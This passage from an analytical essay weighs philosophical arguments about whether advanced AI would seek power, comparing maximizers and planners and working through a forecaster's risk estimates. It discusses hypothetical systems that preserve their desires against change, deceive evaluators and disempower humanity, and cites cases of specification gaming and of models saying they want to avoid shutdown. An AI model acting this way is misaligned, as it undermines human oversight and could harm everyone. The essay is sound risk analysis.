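Thorstad also questions whether a real agent could easily have had reshuffled values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes most reshufflings favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He makes the same point about an AI system with imperfect but substantial moral learning.

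Counting would be more reasonable if developers had no influence over what their systems came to value. Thorstad calls this assumption "designer neutrality" and says that anyone who thinks choosing the right reward will be hard needs to argue for that view. Carlsmith does so by pointing to the failures of proxies and of generalization. He cites earlier work by Turner as a formal version of a similar argument, but his own argument does not depend on Turner's theorem.

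The theorem is about agents that follow optimal policies, so it applies to maximizers. Even if it described them perfectly, it would support the forecaster's 50% but would not settle whether her 20% is right. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that something similar would hold for trained systems, because different rewards would train different internal goals. Thorstad replies that this claim goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument.

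### Gallow's random desires

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion by a different route. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that her desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks which choices those desires would make rational. In any single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever the acts are. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being the one she chooses, so none can have more than a 50% chance. With four acts, the limits are 12.5% and 62.5%. (These limits assume that she can care about which act she performs as well as about its results.)

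She does have a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's example with three acts, her chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. She is also biased towards keeping choices open. Suppose she sees five different prizes, one each day, and can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If their values to her are independent draws from the same distribution, the first prize has a 20% chance of being the best, so she has an 80% chance of waiting.

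Her bias towards preserving her desires works in a similar way. In Gallow's simplest case, changing her desires would lead her to choose prize A later, while keeping them would let her choose between A and B. She compares three outcomes: A with changed desires, A with her present ones, and B with her present ones. If the values of these outcomes are again independent draws from one distribution, changing her desires gives the best outcome a third of the time, so she has a two-thirds chance of keeping her desires.

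Gallow doesn't think these biases amount to a drive for power, or even for survival. If Sia can choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that leads to another choice if she survives, the bias towards further choices favours the roulette. Eliminating people might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents create many of the decisions an agent faces. And an act can be more likely than the alternatives without being likely. A person asked to choose a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034 but probably won't choose either.

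The prize example can also support the other side. Most of Sia's possible plans begin with waiting, so waiting is very likely even though no single plan is. If most real-world plans began with gaining computing power or money, that first step could be likely too, even if Sia were no more likely to choose one plan than another. Whether real plans begin this way depends on facts about the world that Gallow's results don't settle. He calls for more empirical work on what AI systems will want.

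*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses similar tools and finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But it also concludes that the claim may predict little, because one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For instance, a system might have to choose between more money and more political influence, and without knowing its goals, nobody could say which a power-seeker would take.

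Gallow assumes throughout that Sia maximizes expected utility. His results are therefore reasons to doubt that even maximizers will seek power, and a forecaster who accepts them should lower both her 50% and her 20%. If she halves both, her total with the later shares falls from 24.2% to 12.2%. With the earlier shares, from when she still expected maximizers, it would have fallen from 42.2% to 21.2%. Gallow's results give her a good reason to lower her estimate, but that reason doesn't depend on weakening the premise about goals.

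### How much power a system would seek

People often say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain resources. This could mean that resources would be useful to the system or that it will pursue them. Gallow calls moving from the first meaning to the second a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends the weaker claim and then uses the stronger one. More resources might be useful to a system whose only goal is to bring its owner a quart of milk as soon as possible, but collecting them would delay the milk.

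Thorstad adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. As an example of pursuing money mildly, he says that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Fewer people would rob a bank, and very few want to rule the world, partly because most find the prospect unappealing. Carlsmith acknowledges that not all misaligned power-seeking is this serious, and credits Garfinkel with the example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions.

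Systems can also be misaligned to very different degrees. One that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned by most definitions. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment severe enough to matter. A system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value some other goal so much that achievable progress on it outweighed that harm. He doubts that the usual examples show either. In one, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

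Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, make a similar point about states. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. This analogy is only partly reassuring, since states also hold back because their rivals can fight, and a much more capable AI system might not face that constraint. Carlsmith's argument also doesn't depend on humans going extinct.

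These objections don't distinguish planners from maximizers very well. A utility function can include people's welfare, so a maximizer might share Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks, while a planner might have none. The objections are to assuming extreme goals, and the forecaster could apply them to either class.

### Weak goal-directedness

Katja Grace's objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) applies more directly to the difference between the classes. The paper lists three reasons people give for expecting goal-directed AI: goal-directed behaviour is valuable, training may produce it by accident, and coherence arguments may imply that somewhat goal-directed systems will become more so. She argues that these reasons needn't all support the same kind. A utility maximizer would have a zealous drive to control the universe, but businesses may get more value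 from what she calls pseudo-agents, which pursue goals without the same interest in controlling everything.

If she is right, demand for useful systems supports the forecaster's 70% for other planners but gives no particular support to the 20% she keeps for maximizers. That demand may also justify a lower risk estimate for the other planners, since customers would have reason to avoid systems that tried to take over the company whatever task they were given.

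According to Grace's third reason, a weakly goal-directed system that noticed its own inconsistencies might remove them and come to resemble a maximizer. It is hard to predict which goals it would end up with, or how far the process would go. If half of the planners in the example later became maximizers, the shares would be 55%, 35% and 10%, and the total would rise from 24.2% to 34.7%. To keep the lower figure, the forecaster has to think both that weakly goal-directed systems are safer and that they will mostly stay weakly goal-directed.

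Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work answers Grace's objections or that the objections disappear if one makes a slightly different argument for AI risk. They think current alignment methods are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe. Their second reply is fair as long as one estimates the probability of the new argument separately. An objection to maximizers doesn't apply to an argument about planners, but that argument may support a lower estimate of risk.

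### Why planners might be just as dangerous

Someone who thinks the estimate should stay near 50% for other planners can argue that the danger from maximizers always came from their planning. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A planner with the wrong objective could predict how people would try to stop it and choose its actions accordingly. That would make it an opponent, perhaps one more intelligent than the people trying to stop it. It wouldn't need complete preferences or a single permanent goal to do this.

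People are the best example of planners that gained a lot of power without being strict maximizers. Richard Ngo, who restated the case for concern in 2020 without using expected utility maximization, calls one version of this comparison the "second species argument": chimpanzees are at the mercy of people because people are more intelligent, so people should be careful about creating something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas developers control many aspects of how they train AI systems.

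Yudkowsky has argued that optimizing anything hard enough may produce planning. Natural selection doesn't plan, but by favouring organisms that reproduced, it eventually produced people, who do. This is a reason to move some of the forecaster's last 10% from non-planners to planners. It isn't a reason to move any of it to maximizers, since people plan without maximizing any simple function. Soares's comments on Carlsmith's report support a similar change, because Soares thought any system able to design a machine for a specific job must already direct its thinking at consequences.

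Ngo's work also suggests a route to power-seeking that avoids most of the dispute about instrumental convergence. If gaining power often accompanied good performance in training, a system might come to value power for its own sake. Gallow's results wouldn't apply, because the system's desires would no longer be a random draw. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but sets it aside to focus on power as a means, so his report is little help in judging how likely it is.

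These arguments count strongly against giving planners a risk close to the 2% for non-planners, but they don't show that planners are as dangerous as maximizers. A planner with short-term objectives might give up a long attempt to take over when its task changed, and one with gaps in its preferences might have no reason to resist a change to its goals. Such planners would be equally dangerous only if a catastrophe required little persistence from any one system. That is possible, since many short-term planners working for competing companies could together take control away from people. But for the risk to be equal, the planners' individual limits would have to reduce it less than critics expect.

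### Arguments that change while the conclusion stays

Some writers have suspected that people concerned about AI kept their conclusion and replaced the arguments for it. Carlsmith notes that Tom Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo suggested in 2018 or 2019 that the arguments had shifted or drifted, and adds that Ngo's views have since changed. The worry applies to sudden jumps in capability as well as utility functions, since both became less central to many people's arguments.

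Carlsmith replies that the basic argument about powerful agents with problematic objectives has hardly changed for him and various others he knows. He doesn't treat a sudden jump in capability as essential to the argument, though people sometimes do.

That is a good answer for someone whose estimate never depended on maximizers. They would have put the risk for other planners near 50% from the start, so shifting probability from maximizers to other planners would hardly have changed the total. The answer is less convincing for someone whose main reason to expect dangerous goals was the coherence theorems. If the forecaster in the example lost confidence in maximizers and still reported 42.2%, she must have raised the risk for other planners from 20% to about 46% at the same time. She might have good reasons for that, but a critic could fairly ask what they were and whether she already had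 them before she lost confidence in maximizers.

Thorstad describes another replacement, in which theorists turned to formal theorems about power-seeking because informal arguments had failed to persuade people. They may have been looking for support for a conclusion they had already reached, but people also formalize an argument when they think a claim is true and want to check it properly. An argument's history can be a reason to examine each new version more closely, but it can't show that the new version is wrong. Garfinkel, who warned about the pattern, lowered his own estimate because he found particular steps unconvincing.

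### If catastrophe needs no AI agent

The premise about goals would matter less if AI could cause a catastrophe without having goals of its own. Carlsmith thinks power-seeking is the most worrying route because a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't resist when people try to stop it. This is a reason to give systems that don't plan a low risk, such as 2%.

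Some people reply that humans can supply the planning. An intelligence agency might have a system that is superhuman at hacking and persuasion but never chooses its own targets. Officials could choose them and decide when to act or hide. The people who directed Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had the objectives and understanding of power that the worm lacked. A small group with much more capable tools might be able to disempower everyone else. People already have long-term plans and a desire for power, so this could happen before anyone built a dangerous AI planner.

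Suppose the forecaster adds a 10% chance of such a catastrophe in every kind of future, independent of the risks she has already counted. Her total rises from 42.2% to 48.0% with the earlier shares and from 24.2% to 31.8% with the later ones. Losing confidence in maximizers now lowers the total by about a third, instead of by more than 40%. If all three kinds of system carried the same risk, changing the shares would not affect the total.

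An estimate for AI as a whole should include catastrophes of this kind, but Carlsmith's estimate excludes them because it concerns systems that seek power in ways their designers didn't intend. A forecaster who switched from the narrower question to the broader one without saying so could keep the same number after abandoning the maximizer premise, but the old and new numbers would be estimates of different things.

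### What the behaviour of AI systems can show

Much of the disagreement about planners is about what they will do, so observing them should help more than proving further theorems. The evidence that Hadshar reviewed in 2023 was much stronger for faulty objectives than for power-seeking. One database listed more than 70 cases in which AI systems met the literal terms of a goal without doing what people wanted. In one case that affected real patients, a healthcare system used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than white patients who had fewer chronic illnesses. The harm was serious, but the system wasn't planning or trying to gain anything.

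Two results she discusses suggested that such problems could grow with capability. In one study, researchers gave reinforcement-learning agents of different abilities goals that were slightly wrong. The more capable agents departed further from what the researchers intended, sometimes suddenly. In another, larger language models and those with more training on human feedback were more likely to say they wanted power or wanted to avoid being shut down. The first result is about mistaken goals in general and the second is about what models said when asked, so neither shows a planner taking power because it would help with a task.

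Thorstad tried a similar question on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that language models understand more than the literal goal someone gives them, unlike the agents in many older examples. In his June 2026 paper, he wrote that in no existing example had a system generalized its goal nearly as badly as his opponents' argument requires.

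The refusal shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan, which weakens arguments that assume a powerful system would misunderstand its instructions. It is much weaker evidence about what a planner would do while carrying out a task. As Thorstad notes, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by announcing its plan, so a safe system and a deceptive one would probably give the same answer. In his 2024 paper, he also distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and the test mostly measures understanding.

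Hadshar's review found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking, but this was weak evidence even then, and it doesn't cover the much more capable agents companies have released since. One researcher she interviewed thought the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. The same researcher put about 60% of the weight on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples, but said these numbers were rough guesses.

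A newer agent that exceeds the limits its operators set hasn't necessarily sought power either. It may have misunderstood the limits or been wrong about which computers it was allowed to use. Researchers could test instrumental convergence by running two versions of the same task in a closed environment, one where extra access would help the agent finish and one where it wouldn't. If the agent took the access mainly in the first version, that would fit the hypothesis. If it took the access equally often in both, a habit from training or a desire for power itself would be a better explanation. Researchers could also check whether the agent gave up the access after finishing the task. This would help show how far it differed from a maximizer, which would usually have further uses for the access.

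How much a result should change the forecaster's estimate depends on how much more or less likely that result is if planners are dangerous than if they aren't. Suppose her 20% is the average of two views she considers equally likely, one in which planners carry a 30% risk and one in which they carry a 10% risk. If the chance of finding no examples by 2023 was 95% on the first view and 100% on the second, finding none should have lowered the 20% only to 19.7%. A result ten times as likely on the first view as on the second would raise the 20% to about 28%, and her total from 24.2% to 29.9%. Her total would still be well below the 42.2% she started with, because evidence that some planners seek power when it helps them doesn't show that they would seek as much of it as a maximizer.
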